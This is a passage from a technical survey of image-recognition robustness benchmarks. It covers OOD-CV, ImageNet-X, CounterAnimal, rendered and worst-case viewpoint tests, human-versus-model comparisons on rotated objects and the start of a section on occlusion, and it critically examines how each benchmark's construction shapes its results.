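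Taesiri and colleagues record the source of every image, so anyone can calculate separate scores for sketches and for ObjectNet photographs. These scores help show which kinds of image a model handles badly, but not why. Because ImageNet-Hard leaves out the ObjectNet photographs that CLIP classified correctly, nobody can tell from its pictures whether a rotated chair is harder to classify than an upright one.

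The corrupted pictures are easier to interpret because each can be compared with its clean original. If a model recognises the original but not the corrupted copy, the corruption is the likely cause. If it fails on both, the cause may be the label or the object itself. CLIP failed on about 600 clean photographs, so with six corruptions each, up to 3,600 of the benchmark's corrupted images could fall into this second group.

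## Real photographs in which one factor changes

To find the cause of errors, some benchmarks try to use real photographs that differ from the training images in one nuisance factor, such as pose or background, but are otherwise similar. This difference is called a controlled nuisance shift. In a dataset-wide shift, many properties change at once. ObjectNet, for example, varies rotation, viewpoint and background together, so a low score on it can't be attributed to any one of them.

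Researchers can link errors to a factor in three ways:

- **Annotating:** people record which factors stand out in existing photographs, and researchers compare error rates. If night-time photographs also tend to show small animals, dark pictures will have more errors even if darkness makes no difference.
- **Selecting:** researchers collect new photographs that are unusual in one respect. These show different objects from the ordinary photographs, so other properties may differ by accident.
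- **Manipulating:** researchers change the factor for the same object, as ImageNet-E did with backgrounds. A drop in accuracy must then come from the change, or from flaws in the editing.

ImageNet-X relies on annotation, while OOD-CV and CounterAnimal rely on selection.

### How OOD-CV separates training and test photographs

As the source of training photographs for OOD-CV, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2021) chose PASCAL3D+, a collection of photographs labelled with each object's class, position and 3D pose. They used ten kinds of rigid object, including cars, boats, chairs and trains, and left out bottles and televisions because they could not find enough unusual photographs of them. They built the benchmark in five steps:

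1. They searched the web for a class name plus an odd attribute, such as "car+hotdog" or "motorbike+batman".
2. They sorted the results by unusual shape, pose, texture, context or weather, and discarded photographs with none of these or more than one.
3. For pose and shape, they also divided PASCAL3D+ itself, so that the training and test photographs had no poses or shapes in common.
4. Three people looked through the training photographs and removed any that were too similar to the test photographs.
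5. Annotators drew a box around each object, picked the most similar 3D computer model and aligned it with the object. At least two other people checked each annotation.

The first version has 2,632 photographs from the web. *OOD-CV-v2* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) has 7,983 test photographs for the same five factors, some of them found through Chinese-language searches on Baidu. It also adds artificially occluded objects as a sixth factor. Both versions have 8,532 training photographs.

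The benchmark scores models on several tasks. For classification, the model is given only the part of the photograph inside the object's box and predicts the object's class. For detection, it finds the objects in the full photograph. For 3D pose estimation, it estimates an object's rotation, and an answer within 30 degrees of the true rotation counts as correct. The second version adds 6D pose estimation, which covers position and rotation.

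### Accuracy by factor

The table gives scores in per cent, with mean average precision for detection and accuracy for the other tasks.

| Task and model | Ordinary | Shape | Pose | Texture | Context | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, ResNet-50 (first version) | 85.2 | 73.2 | 73.8 | 76.2 | 78.7 | 69.2 |
| Classification, ResNet-50 (v2) | 83.9 | 68.7 | 76.1 | 67.6 | 65.1 | 71.5 |
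| Classification, MobileNetV3-Large (v2) | 79.5 | 64.3 | 71.3 | 62.3 | 60.2 | 64.7 |
| Detection, Faster R-CNN (v2) | 40.6 | 34.9 | 30.4 | 34.6 | 27.0 | 28.3 |
| Detection, RetinaNet (v2) | 43.9 | 39.2 | 33.4 | 37.4 | 27.8 | 31.3 |
| 3D pose, ResNet-50 | 62.4 | 43.5 | 45.2 | 51.4 | 50.8 | 49.5 |
| 3D pose, NeMo | 66.7 | 51.7 | 56.9 | 52.6 | 51.3 | 49.8 |

For classification, the two versions rank the factors differently. In the first version, unusual weather lowered ResNet-50's score by 16.0 points and unusual context by only 6.5, so Zhao and colleagues concluded that the classifier relied little on context. In the second, context lowered the score by 18.8 points, more than any other factor except occlusion, and weather lowered it by 12.4. A caption in the second paper still calls weather the most harmful factor for classification, but the numbers beside it contradict this. The network and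 the five factors were the same, so the ranking evidently depends on which photographs represent each factor.

The mix of objects may be part of the reason. In the second version, chairs, sofas and dining tables make up 51% of the texture photographs, 25% of the context photographs and 6% of the weather photographs, compared with 22% of the ordinary ones. If furniture is harder to classify than vehicles, texture will look more harmful than it is, and weather will look less harmful than it is. Averaging accuracy over the ten classes with equal weight would reduce this problem.

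The result for detection is more consistent. Of the five factors, unusual context lowered Faster R-CNN's score the most in both versions, by half in the first and by a third in the second. Detectors process the whole scene, whereas classifiers receive cropped images with most of the context removed.

For 3D pose estimation, the ResNet-50 model's performance dropped most on unfamiliar shapes and poses. The 3D pose figures are identical in the two papers, although the second reports that all experiments were re-run on the larger dataset, so they probably come from the first version. In the 6D task, unfamiliar poses were by far the hardest, reducing the accuracy of a method based on Faster R-CNN from 52.4% to 14.6%.

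Two unusual factors together can lower a model's score by more than the sum of their separate effects. In the first version, unusual pose alone lowered ResNet-50's score by 11.4 points and unusual context alone by 6.5, but photographs with both lowered it by 24.5.

### Augmentation and architecture

Data augmentation helped with some factors, but it helped less in the second version. AugMix, which blends a training image with heavily altered copies of it, changed ResNet-50's accuracy by the following percentage points.

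| Version | Shape | Pose | Texture | Context | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOD-CV | −0.2 | −0.5 | +5.9 | +3.9 | +6.0 |
| OOD-CV-v2 | +0.2 | +0.1 | −0.5 | +1.7 | +3.0 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that augmentation helps with changes in appearance but not in geometry, because it alters colours and textures and leaves an object's shape and pose unchanged. The weather results support this in both versions, but the texture results support it only in the first. Detection in the second version is an exception for geometry, since training on images repainted in artistic styles improved Faster R-CNN by 1.5 points on unfamiliar shapes and 1.2 on unfamiliar poses.

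Replacing ResNet-50 with Swin-T, a transformer of similar size, made little difference to robustness. NeMo, which represents an object's 3D geometry explicitly, was more robust to changes in geometry. In 3D pose estimation, unfamiliar poses lowered its score by 9.8 points, compared with 17.2 for the ResNet-50 model. But changes in texture, context and weather lowered NeMo's score more than the ResNet-50 model's.

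### ImageNet-X: labels for existing photographs

*ImageNet-X* (Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022) adds labels to the 50,000 existing photographs in the ImageNet validation set. Trained annotators compared each image with three typical images of its class and marked which of 16 factors differed. The typical images were those that ResNet-50 classified correctly with the most confidence. The annotators also described the difference in words, and the researchers used these descriptions to pick one main factor per image.

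Their measure of weakness is the error ratio:

error ratio = (1 − accuracy on images with the factor) / (1 − accuracy on all images)

A ratio of 1 means the model misclassifies these images at its usual rate. A vision transformer with 84% accuracy had ratios slightly above 2 for texture, occlusion and subcategory (an unusual breed or type within the class). It therefore misclassified about a third of those images, compared with 16% overall.

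Across 2,200 models, the weaknesses were much the same whatever the architecture or training method. Models trained on more data were more accurate on every factor. Labelling errors are one possible explanation for the shared weaknesses. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues checked ImageNet's labels against a later relabelling project, the labels were least accurate for the same factors on which the best models did worst. An unusual breed may be hard for a model to recognise, but it is also easy for a person to mislabel, and the annotations can't be used to tell which problem caused a model's low score.

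The low error ratio for pose also needs careful interpretation, because annotators marked a difference in pose for about 80% of the images. The label therefore covers ordinary side views as well as unusual ones. Studies dedicated to unusual viewpoints are a much harder test. Some other factors are too rare for precise estimates. Texture is the main factor for only 283 images, and multiple objects for only 41.

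Youbi Idrissi and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 repeatedly, varying the strength of data augmentation. Randomly changing the colours of training images made errors less concentrated on images with unusual colour or brightness, but more concentrated on images with unusual poses. They interpret the increase for poses as a harmful side effect on an unrelated factor.

However, an error ratio can rise without any new errors. Suppose that half of 1,000 images differ mainly in pose and half mainly in colour, and that a model misclassifies 100 in each half. Both ratios are 1. If augmentation halves the colour errors, the overall error rate falls from 20% to 15%, and the ratio for pose rises to 0.20 / 0.15 = 1.33, although the model still misclassifies 100 pose images. To show that augmentation made a model worse on one factor, researchers would need to report the error rate for each factor as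 well as the ratio.

### CounterAnimal: the same animals on two backgrounds

CounterAnimal contains photographs of 45 kinds of animal, each on two backgrounds, such as polar bears on snow and on grass. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) argued that older ImageNet-based tests were designed around the weaknesses of ImageNet models and could miss those of CLIP. They wanted to measure reliance on spurious correlations, where a model recognises an object by something that often appears with it, such as snow.

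The dataset began with 300 to 800 recent photographs of each animal from iNaturalist. Unclear photographs were removed, and the backgrounds were labelled by hand. A CLIP ViT-B/32 model trained on LAION-400M was then tested on the photographs, and an animal was kept only if the model's accuracy on it varied by more than 5% between backgrounds. For each of these animals, photographs with the background on which CLIP did best went into the "easy" group, and those with the background on which it did worst went into the "hard" group. The final dataset has 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs.

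For polar bears, the filter model's accuracy was 97.6% on snow and 70.9% on grass. Its average accuracy over all 45 animals was 67.1% on easy photographs and 37.0% on hard ones. Every other CLIP model in the study also did worse on the hard photographs. OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, for example, scored 85.4% on the easy ones and 70.3% on the hard ones. Larger models and models trained on more carefully filtered data had smaller gaps, but adding more data did not reliably narrow the gap.

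The multimodal language models LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 had gaps of 10.0 and 8.3 points when choosing from 20 classes. Both scored below 50% even on the easy photographs, so their small gaps are weak evidence of robustness.

The paper claimed that supervised ImageNet models are more robust than CLIP to these backgrounds. An earlier version, *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), raised this in its title and called the two groups "common" and "counter". The revised names, "easy" and "hard", are more accurate because CLIP's accuracy determined which background went into which group.

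### How the choice of filter affects the comparison

To test the effect of this choice, Wang and colleagues built a second version, using ResNet-50 to select the backgrounds. The table gives the gap between easy and hard photographs in percentage points.

| Model | Backgrounds chosen by CLIP | Backgrounds chosen by ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M (the CLIP filter) | 30.2 | 19.7 |
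| CLIP ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 16.5 | 17.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 15.1 | 14.1 |
| ResNet-50, supervised (the ResNet filter) | 15.4 | 27.7 |
| ViT-B/16, supervised | 10.0 | 18.4 |
| ConvNeXt-L, supervised | 7.7 | 12.7 |

With ResNet-50 as the filter, the supervised models lose most of their apparent advantage. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that models learn different spurious correlations from different training data. That may be true, but the result also means CounterAnimal cannot show which group of models is more robust in general.

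Choosing the best and worst backgrounds also inflates the gap used in the filter, because measured accuracy varies by chance. Suppose a model is 60% accurate on an animal regardless of background, and there are 100 photographs on each of four backgrounds. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 4.9 points, so the best and worst backgrounds will differ by about 10 points on average, well above the 5% threshold.

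Chance cannot explain the gap that so many other models also have, unless they share the filter's errors on individual photographs. Wang and colleagues offer some evidence that rarity matters. They searched LAION-5B, a larger web collection, for each animal and counted the backgrounds in the most relevant results. The easy background was more common for 36 of the 44 animals they list, although many of the counts were very small.

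### Background or a harder photograph

Even a real difference between the two groups may not come from the background. For example, flamingos in the "sky" group are likely to be flying and those in the "water" group standing. The birds then differ in pose and perhaps in distance from the camera.

*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) tests the effect of the background directly by removing it. The researchers used a segmentation model to cut out the animals, placed them on plain grey and cropped the pictures around them. If the background caused the whole gap between the easy and hard photographs, removing it should have closed the gap. For CLIP ViT-L/14, the gap shrank from 15.0 points to 8.5. The researchers conclude that the background is a factor, but that the hard photographs are also harder for other reasons.

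The method used the correct label to help choose which cut-out to classify, which might have distorted the result. But choosing without the label left a similar gap of 8.8 points. Imperfect cut-outs are a more serious concern. An animal partly hidden by branches may lose more of its outline than one standing on snow, which would keep the gap large even after the background is removed.

*Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) tested which parts of each picture CLIP relied on by grouping similar patches of the image, blocking one group at a time and measuring how much the match with the predicted class weakened. CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Only 6.23% of its errors on the easy photographs and 7.26% on the hard ones depended mainly on the background. Such errors occurred on about 2.0% of all the easy photographs and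 3.4% of all the hard ones, so they account for only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rate. In most errors, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

This probably understates the role of background. Water may help CLIP identify a water ouzel, as in one of the paper's examples. Without the water, CLIP might rely on the bird and mistake it for a similar species. The method would attribute that error to the bird, although the missing water caused it. Rubinstein and colleagues' test is more informative here because it removes both helpful and misleading backgrounds.

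Agarwal and colleagues also built COVAR, which edits the backgrounds of photographs instead of selecting photographs with different backgrounds. An image-editing model placed objects from 1,650 ImageNet photographs in 20 settings each, such as a beach, a kitchen or a railway track. CLIP ViT-B/16 lost 23.8 points on average, but almost none for some classes and more than 50 for others. People rated the edits 4.86 out of 5 on average for preserving the object, according to the supplement to *Concept Regions Matter* (2026). Damaged objects are therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the drop, but other effects of the editing, such as unnatural lighting or edges, may contribute to it.

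### Rare in a small training set, familiar on the web

Like the drawings in ImageNet-R, OOD-CV's photographs may not be out of distribution for a model pretrained on web-scale data. LAION-400M is almost 50,000 times larger than OOD-CV's training set, and Zhao and colleagues found their unusual photographs through ordinary web searches, so pictures of this kind exist online.

This problem already affects the published OOD-CV classification results. The classifiers were pretrained on ImageNet, but similar images were removed only from OOD-CV's own training photographs. ResNet-50 could therefore have learned about some of the "unseen" poses and textures during pretraining. The 3D pose models started from random weights, so their results are a better test of generalisation.

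Neither OOD-CV paper tests a model with web-scale pretraining. A low score from such a model would show a weakness whether or not it had seen similar pictures in training, but a high score could mean only that it had seen them. To rule that out, researchers would have to label pose or texture in millions of images and run a retraining experiment like the one Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran on drawings.

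CounterAnimal tries to avoid the problem by starting from the behaviour of a web-trained model, and researchers still use it. *SwordBench* (2026) trains on CounterAnimal's common photographs to study how to control what image representations encode. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) uses pairs of similar animals, such as ptarmigans and prairie chickens, and trains a classifier on photographs that show each animal against only one background. Most of the test photographs swap the backgrounds. The swapped combinations are therefore absent from the classifier's final training stage, but they may have appeared in the underlying model's pretraining data.

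Other evidence conflicts with the claim that CLIP is the less robust kind of model. *From What to How* (2025) tested whether models could tell pictures of a class from pictures that contained only something associated with it. CLIP was more robust to these spurious correlations than linear classifiers, and larger CLIP models did better, as they had on CounterAnimal. CLIP did worse when a class name was ambiguous, such as "crane" for a bird or a machine, or when a picture contained misleading text.

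## Unusual viewpoints and poses

A picture can show an object from an unfamiliar side for several reasons. The camera viewpoint is the camera's position and direction, such as looking down at a garden chair from a balcony. Pose is the object's orientation, such as the same chair lying on its side. In an accidental view, the camera lines up with the object so exactly that its three-dimensional shape disappears, as when a dinner plate seen from the edge looks like a thin line.

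A change in viewpoint and a change in pose can give an object the same outline in an image. For example, tilting the camera by 90 degrees or tipping over a chair in a garden will make the chair appear on its side, but tilting the camera also turns the garden.

In OOD-CV, the photographs of unusual poses show different objects from the photographs of ordinary poses. Tests devoted to viewpoint and pose mostly use 3D computer models, which let researchers show the same object from any side and change nothing else.

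### Rendered objects with known angles

A renderer can turn a 3D model around three axes. Yaw turns an object on the spot, like a swivel chair. Pitch tips it forwards or backwards, and roll tips it sideways.

Researchers at Meta and two partner institutions built the datasets in *PUG* (2023) with Unreal Engine, a video game engine. One of them, PUG: ImageNet, has 88,328 pictures made from 724 3D models in 151 ImageNet classes. Factors including camera angle, object pose, size, texture, light and background vary one at a time. The table gives top-1 accuracy in per cent when only the camera or only the object turns.

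| Model | ImageNet photographs | Yaw: camera, object | Pitch: camera, object | Roll: camera, object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.5 | 38.1, 38.0 | 33.1, 23.6 | 26.9, 22.9 |
| Swin | 83.6 | 56.0, 56.9 | 45.6, 35.3 | 41.8, 34.2 |
| DINOv2 | 84.5 | 45.6, 47.5 | 41.1, 28.8 | 37.4, 28.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (LAION-400M) | 72.8 | 52.3, 51.8 | 39.8, 29.0 | 35.7, 26.4 |

ResNet-50 scores only 29.5% on rendered scenes when the background changes and 13.6% when the light changes, so something other than pose must make these scenes hard for it. The large gap in scores between photographs and rendered pictures therefore does not measure sensitivity to pose.

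Models score 14 to 25 points lower when an object pitches or rolls than when it turns on the spot. This is consistent with a shortage of unusual views in the training data, since people photograph cars and chairs from every side but seldom upside down. Pitching or rolling the camera lowers accuracy less than doing the same to the object, possibly because the object stays aligned with its surroundings when the camera tilts. A narrower range of camera angles could also explain the difference.

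### Searching for the worst view

*ViewFool* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) searched for the views on which a classifier does worst, instead of sampling angles evenly. It represented each object as a neural radiance field (NeRF), a small neural network trained on about 100 pictures of the object from known camera positions. Given a point in space and a viewing direction, the network outputs a colour and a density. To render a new view, software follows a line from the camera through each pixel and adds up the colours along it, with dense points hiding what is behind them.

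Six numbers describe a view v: three camera angles and three shifts in position. ViewFool looks for a probability distribution p over views that maximises

E[L(f(R(v)), y)] + λ · H(p)

R(v) is the rendered picture, f is the classifier and y is the correct class. The loss L is high when the classifier gives the correct class a low probability, and E is the average over views drawn from p. H is the entropy of p, which is larger when the distribution is more spread out, and λ sets its weight. Without the entropy term, the search could settle on a single point. A region of bad views is more useful, because nobody can place a real camera at exactly the right spot.

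Dong and colleagues ran the search on 100 3D models and limited the camera's range to keep the objects recognisable. The share of misclassified pictures shows how much the search itself adds.

| Views | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary views used to train the NeRFs | 19.3% | 20.7% |
| Random views within the permitted range | 54.0% | 47.5% |
| Views from the region found by the search | 88.8% | 82.1% |

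Random views already cause many errors, and the search raises each model's error rate by about 35 points. The last row therefore shows a worst case, not what a robot or car would encounter by chance.

The failures also occur with real objects. Dong and colleagues filmed eight objects from viewpoints close to those the search had found. ResNet-50 misclassified between 81% and 100% of the frames for seven of them. It recognised the eighth, an orange, in every frame, presumably because an orange looks much the same from all sides.

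ImageNet-V (a different dataset from ImageNet-V2) contains 100 views of each of the 100 3D models, drawn from the regions where ResNet-50 did worst. Most of the 40 classifiers tested scored 70 to 80% on ordinary views, but the best score on ImageNet-V, from a large vision transformer, was 49.85%. The views are therefore hard for other classifiers too, although selecting them against ResNet-50 still affects the size of the gap.

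*Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) introduced a larger successor, ImageNet-V+. It has about 100,000 images of 1,000 3D models, seen from viewpoints chosen to mislead a ViT-B/16 classifier. CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 76.2% on ordinary renderings of these objects and 48.5% on the chosen views. The largest version of BLIP-2, an image-and-text model, fell from 83.8% to 57.9%, a loss of about 26 points. Ruan and colleagues report a loss of 19.5 points for BLIP-2 because they measure the drop from its score on ImageNet photographs, but ordinary renderings are the better control.

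### Large networks in 2022

*Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (Abbas and Deny, 2022) tested 38 networks on rendered images of 17 objects, such as a fire engine and a rocking chair. It rotated the objects in steps around each axis rather than searching for views that networks misclassify. Images of the same objects within 10 degrees of upright served as the control.

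Accuracy was 29.5 points lower on average in unusual poses. Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, a network with 480 million parameters trained on 300 million images as well as ImageNet, had the smallest drop, 14.5 points. Very large networks with huge training sets were thus already fairly robust in 2022. But EfficientNet-L2 still made mistakes that a person probably would not, such as calling a tank turned by 90 degrees a shield.

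Neither a large training set nor a large network was enough alone. A smaller EfficientNet, trained on the same images and by the same method as EfficientNet-L2, did only about as well as networks trained on far less data. SWAG, trained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures, also did worse than EfficientNet-L2. Abbas and Deny point to the difference in data augmentation, which included rotation and shearing for EfficientNet-L2 but only cropping and flipping for SWAG.

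Combining rotation around all three axes with changes in size lowered accuracy further, to about 75% for the best network. For most networks, the result was close to what independent effects would predict:

P(correct when rotated and resized) ≈ P(correct when rotated) × P(correct when resized)

A network that is right 80% of the time under each change alone would be right about 64% of the time under both.

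Abbas and Deny also found a smaller drop in accuracy on real objects, using frames from CO3D, a collection of videos that people filmed while walking around everyday objects. Accuracy was 5.2 points lower on these frames than on ImageNet-V2 photographs of the same classes, and four networks with very large training sets did almost equally well on both. But someone walking around a bicycle rarely films it from below or upside down, so CO3D leaves out many of the hardest views.

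### People and models on the same rotated objects

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) also tested people in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*. They rendered 3D models of 51 objects without backgrounds and tested EfficientNet-L2 on each object in 180 random rotations. Their final set of 147 pictures had 51 upright pictures, 51 rotated ones that the network recognised and only 45 that it did not, because it recognised six objects in every rotation.

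Each question offered the correct class and a wrong one taken from EfficientNet-L2's predictions, so chance accuracy was 50%. Twelve people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and another twelve for 150 milliseconds. A flickering checkerboard then covered the screen for half a second to interrupt further visual processing, and then the two answers appeared. All 24 people later saw the same pictures again with no time limit and took about two seconds on average.

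Ollikka and colleagues gave the same choices to five image classifiers, to SigLIP and to six multimodal language models. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Viewer | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five image classifiers (mean) | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0 | 96.6 |
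| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| SigLIP | 98.0 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4-vision-preview | 100 | 79.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2 | 45.8 |

With enough time, people had no trouble recognizing objects in unusual poses. The classifiers' accuracy fell by over 30 percentage points, and the best of them, SWAG, scored 70.1%. The classifiers scored between 91% and 100% on the same objects turned by up to 10 degrees, so the computer-generated look of the pictures cannot explain the drop.

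Both Gemini models matched human accuracy. Ollikka and colleagues could not tell why, since Google had published little about the training data, but the 3D models were available online and might have been included in it. Claude 3 Opus scored below chance, perhaps partly because answers outside the two options counted as wrong.

The selection of pictures widens the gap between classifiers and people because it over-represents poses that EfficientNet-L2 gets wrong. EfficientNet-L2 missed nearly half of the rotated pictures, but Ollikka and colleagues put its failure rate on random poses at about 14.5%. The classifiers averaged 80.0% on the rotated pictures it recognised and 54.2% on those it missed. Weighted by the 14.5% failure rate, their average would be about 76% (0.855 × 80.0 + 0.145 × 54.2). That is still far below people's 98.9%, so the selection accounts for only part of the gap.

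When people saw images for 40 milliseconds, they were about as inaccurate on unusual poses as the classifiers. This match depends partly on the exposure time, which the researchers chose from pilot tests so that people would score above chance but below perfect. The short exposure also made upright objects harder for people, so their accuracy fell by only about 20 points when objects were rotated, compared with 32 for the classifiers.

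### Different mistakes at the same accuracy

The errors suggest that classifiers and people given a brief glimpse recognise pictures differently, even when they are equally accurate. People shown the pictures for 40 milliseconds did about equally well on those that EfficientNet-L2 recognised and those it missed, while the classifiers did 26 points worse on the ones it missed. The classifiers' errors also overlapped more with one another's than with people's, as measured by error consistency.

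Ollikka and colleagues infer from some examples that people who see an image only briefly rely more on overall structure, while networks rely more on details. All five classifiers chose "matchstick" for a stretcher whose legs resemble matches, but most people chose correctly, perhaps because the stretcher's overall shape rules out a match. People who glimpsed a jellyfish often mistook it for a lampshade, which has a similar outline, while the classifiers got it right. The researchers acknowledge that a proper test of their explanation would have to change the texture of the 3D models independently of their shape.

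GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also scored 18 and 32 points lower, respectively, on the pictures that EfficientNet-L2 missed. The difference was under 5 points for the two Gemini models, so they largely lacked the weakness that the other models shared.

### Measuring instability from a model's features

A model's features, the numbers with which it represents a picture, can also reveal difficult views. In December 2024, Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Not all Views are Created Equal*, tested nine foundation models, including CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2. They call a view unstable if a small movement of the camera changes the features a lot. The instability score of view v is

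ins(v) = (1 / |N(v)|) · Σ d(f(v), f(u))

The sum runs over the neighbouring views u in N(v), f gives the features, and d is cosine distance. For each model, the 3% of views with the highest scores count as unstable.

The pictures came from CO3D and ABO, a set of household products rendered every 5 degrees around a full circle. Michalkiewicz and colleagues used clustering to divide the unstable views into accidental ones, such as a painting seen from its edge, and out-of-distribution ones, whose angle is probably rare in training data. A mattress seen from the front, for example, can look like a closed laptop. The table gives percentage accuracy on ABO.

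| Model | Stable | Out-of-distribution | Accidental |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot (correct class in the top five) | 68.7 | 42.6 | 3.0 |
| CLIP, linear probing | 89.6 | 74.0 | 63.2 |
| DINOv2, linear probing | 95.3 | 76.4 | 72.2 |
| SigLIP, linear probing | 96.0 | 81.8 | 73.8 |

On accidental views, zero-shot CLIP's top-five accuracy was below the 4.9% expected from random guessing among 103 classes. A linear layer trained on the same model's features reached 63.2%. The features may retain useful detail that CLIP's text matching misses. The layer may also have learned that thin strips in this catalogue are usually picture frames.

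The sets of accidental views overlapped moderately between models, averaging 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the sets of out-of-distribution views hardly overlapped (0.12). Michalkiewicz and colleagues explain that accidental views depend on geometry, while out-of-distribution views depend on each model's training. However, some of the views classed as out-of-distribution may also have been accidental. The clusters matched a human annotator's judgement of which views were accidental 78.3% of the time, but calling every unstable view accidental raised the match to 89.8%.

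### Training data, processing time and hidden parts

The explanation with the best experimental support is that the training data contains too few unusual views. Ruan and colleagues fine-tuned two classifiers with extra renderings of 3D objects and tested them on worst-case views.

| Views added to training | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0% | 29.1% |
| Common views | 19.3% | 46.5% |
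| Random views | 33.5% | 67.3% |
| Worst views, updated during training | 59.6% | 83.1% |

Accuracy on ImageNet photographs changed by less than half a point. Random views helped much more than common views, so the gain did not come only from training on rendered objects. Similarly, *Omniview-Tuning* (2024) reports that training a small part of an OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 on many views raised its accuracy on ImageNet-V+ by 16.6 points, to 69.8%, and slightly improved its ImageNet score.

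The benefit carried over only weakly to photographs. Training on worst views raised the ResNet-50's score on ObjectNet from 35.9% to 37.4%. The network may have learned how these classes of 3D model look from odd angles without learning much about rotation in general. Training on more ordinary pictures does not reliably solve the problem either, since SWAG was trained on 3.6 billion images and still struggles with unusual viewpoints.

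Lack of processing time explains human errors better than model errors. People's accuracy on unusual poses rose by almost 19 points when viewing time increased from 40 to 150 milliseconds. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that the extra time lets the brain gather more evidence or pass signals back and forth between visual areas, which the image classifiers they tested cannot do. People improved further without a time limit, but this gain is harder to interpret because they had already glimpsed the picture once and could now see the two answer choices alongside it.

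A machine may not need extra time. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) studied VGGT, a network that processes its input in a single pass. Shape problems that VGGT solved only in its later layers also took people longer, with a correlation of 0.80 between layer and reaction time. The correlation uses averages over groups of trials, so it is stronger than it would be for single trials. The result still suggests that a network can do comparable work in successive layers if its training includes several views of the same scene.

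Hidden parts can make recognition impossible for anyone. They explain failures on accidental views well, but are a poor explanation for most other failures. Abbas and Deny consider it excusable that EfficientNet-L2 confused a hammerhead shark with another shark when its head was out of sight. In Ollikka and colleagues' pictures, the views that people found hardest when hurried often pointed the object's long axis at the camera or concealed a telling detail, such as a watch face. People with unlimited time still chose correctly, so enough information remained to decide between the two answers. Abbas and Deny also found that most networks handled rotation within the picture plane, which hides nothing, only slightly better than rotation that turns parts out of sight.

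### Tests of newer multimodal models

The multimodal models in Ollikka and colleagues' comparison date from 2024 or earlier, before models that reason at length became common. Later work has mostly tested whether models can judge an object's orientation rather than name it.

*AdvDreamer Unveils* (2024) tests something closer to recognition. Its benchmark has 215 pictures of objects in difficult 3D positions, including some recreated with physical objects. Most of the 13 models tested scored below 50%, but the pictures came from a method designed to produce failures, so the scores are weak evidence of how models handle unusual poses in general.

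*Seeing Isn't Orienting* (2025) tested 18 multimodal models on the orientation of objects. They did better on simulated pictures than natural ones, and better on coarse questions than precise ones. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), 12 models averaged 87.8% accuracy at detecting whether an object had rotated, but they estimated the angle poorly. For coarse estimates, a linear layer trained on the models' internal features was much more accurate than their answers, so the features contained some information about the angle that the answers didn't use. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) tested separately whether models can recognise a rotated picture and whether they can predict how an upright one would look after a half turn.

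A model that fails all of these orientation questions can still name an upside-down chair. Researchers could test the processing-time explanation in machines by repeating Ollikka and colleagues' experiment with a current reasoning model, varying how long it reasons, and using new 3D models that have never been online.

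## Partly hidden objects

Occlusion occurs when something in front of an object hides part of it, as a fence may hide part of a tiger. Some loss of accuracy may then be unavoidable, even for an ideal viewer.

Suppose that 20 of 100 pictures of big cats hide everything that separates a jaguar from a leopard. Even an ideal viewer would have to guess on those 20, and would average 90% overall. If hiding parts of the animals lowers a model's accuracy from 100% to 88%, only 2 of the 12 lost points were avoidable. Nobody knows the ideal viewer's score on real photographs, so researchers usually estimate it from people's accuracy.

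### Occlusion levels and types

The occlusion level is the share of an object that something else covers:

occlusion level = hidden area of the object / full area of the object

Researchers can calculate exactly how much of an object is hidden when they cover a complete object themselves. In ordinary photographs, annotators have to imagine the hidden outline, so they usually sort pictures into broad ranges of occlusion. Some studies instead report how much of the object's bounding box, or of the whole picture, is covered. These percentages are not interchangeable, partly because a bounding box can contain a lot of empty space, as a bicycle's does.

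Real occluders were in front of the object when someone took the photograph. Pasted occluders are boxes, textures or cut-out objects that software adds later, so the original picture can serve as a matched control. Diffuse occluders, such as leaves, fences or thin lines, can be real or pasted, and the object shows through the many small gaps in them.

### People and classifiers on real occlusion

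*Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition Tasks?* (Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues, 2024) makes the most direct comparison with people. Kassaw and colleagues built Image Recognition Under Occlusion (IRUO) by cropping about 88,000 pictures of single objects from a video collection. It has 23 classes, such as parrot, tiger and zebra, and three occlusion levels: nothing hidden (0), up to half hidden (1) and more than half hidden (2). They fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained models only on pictures with nothing hidden.

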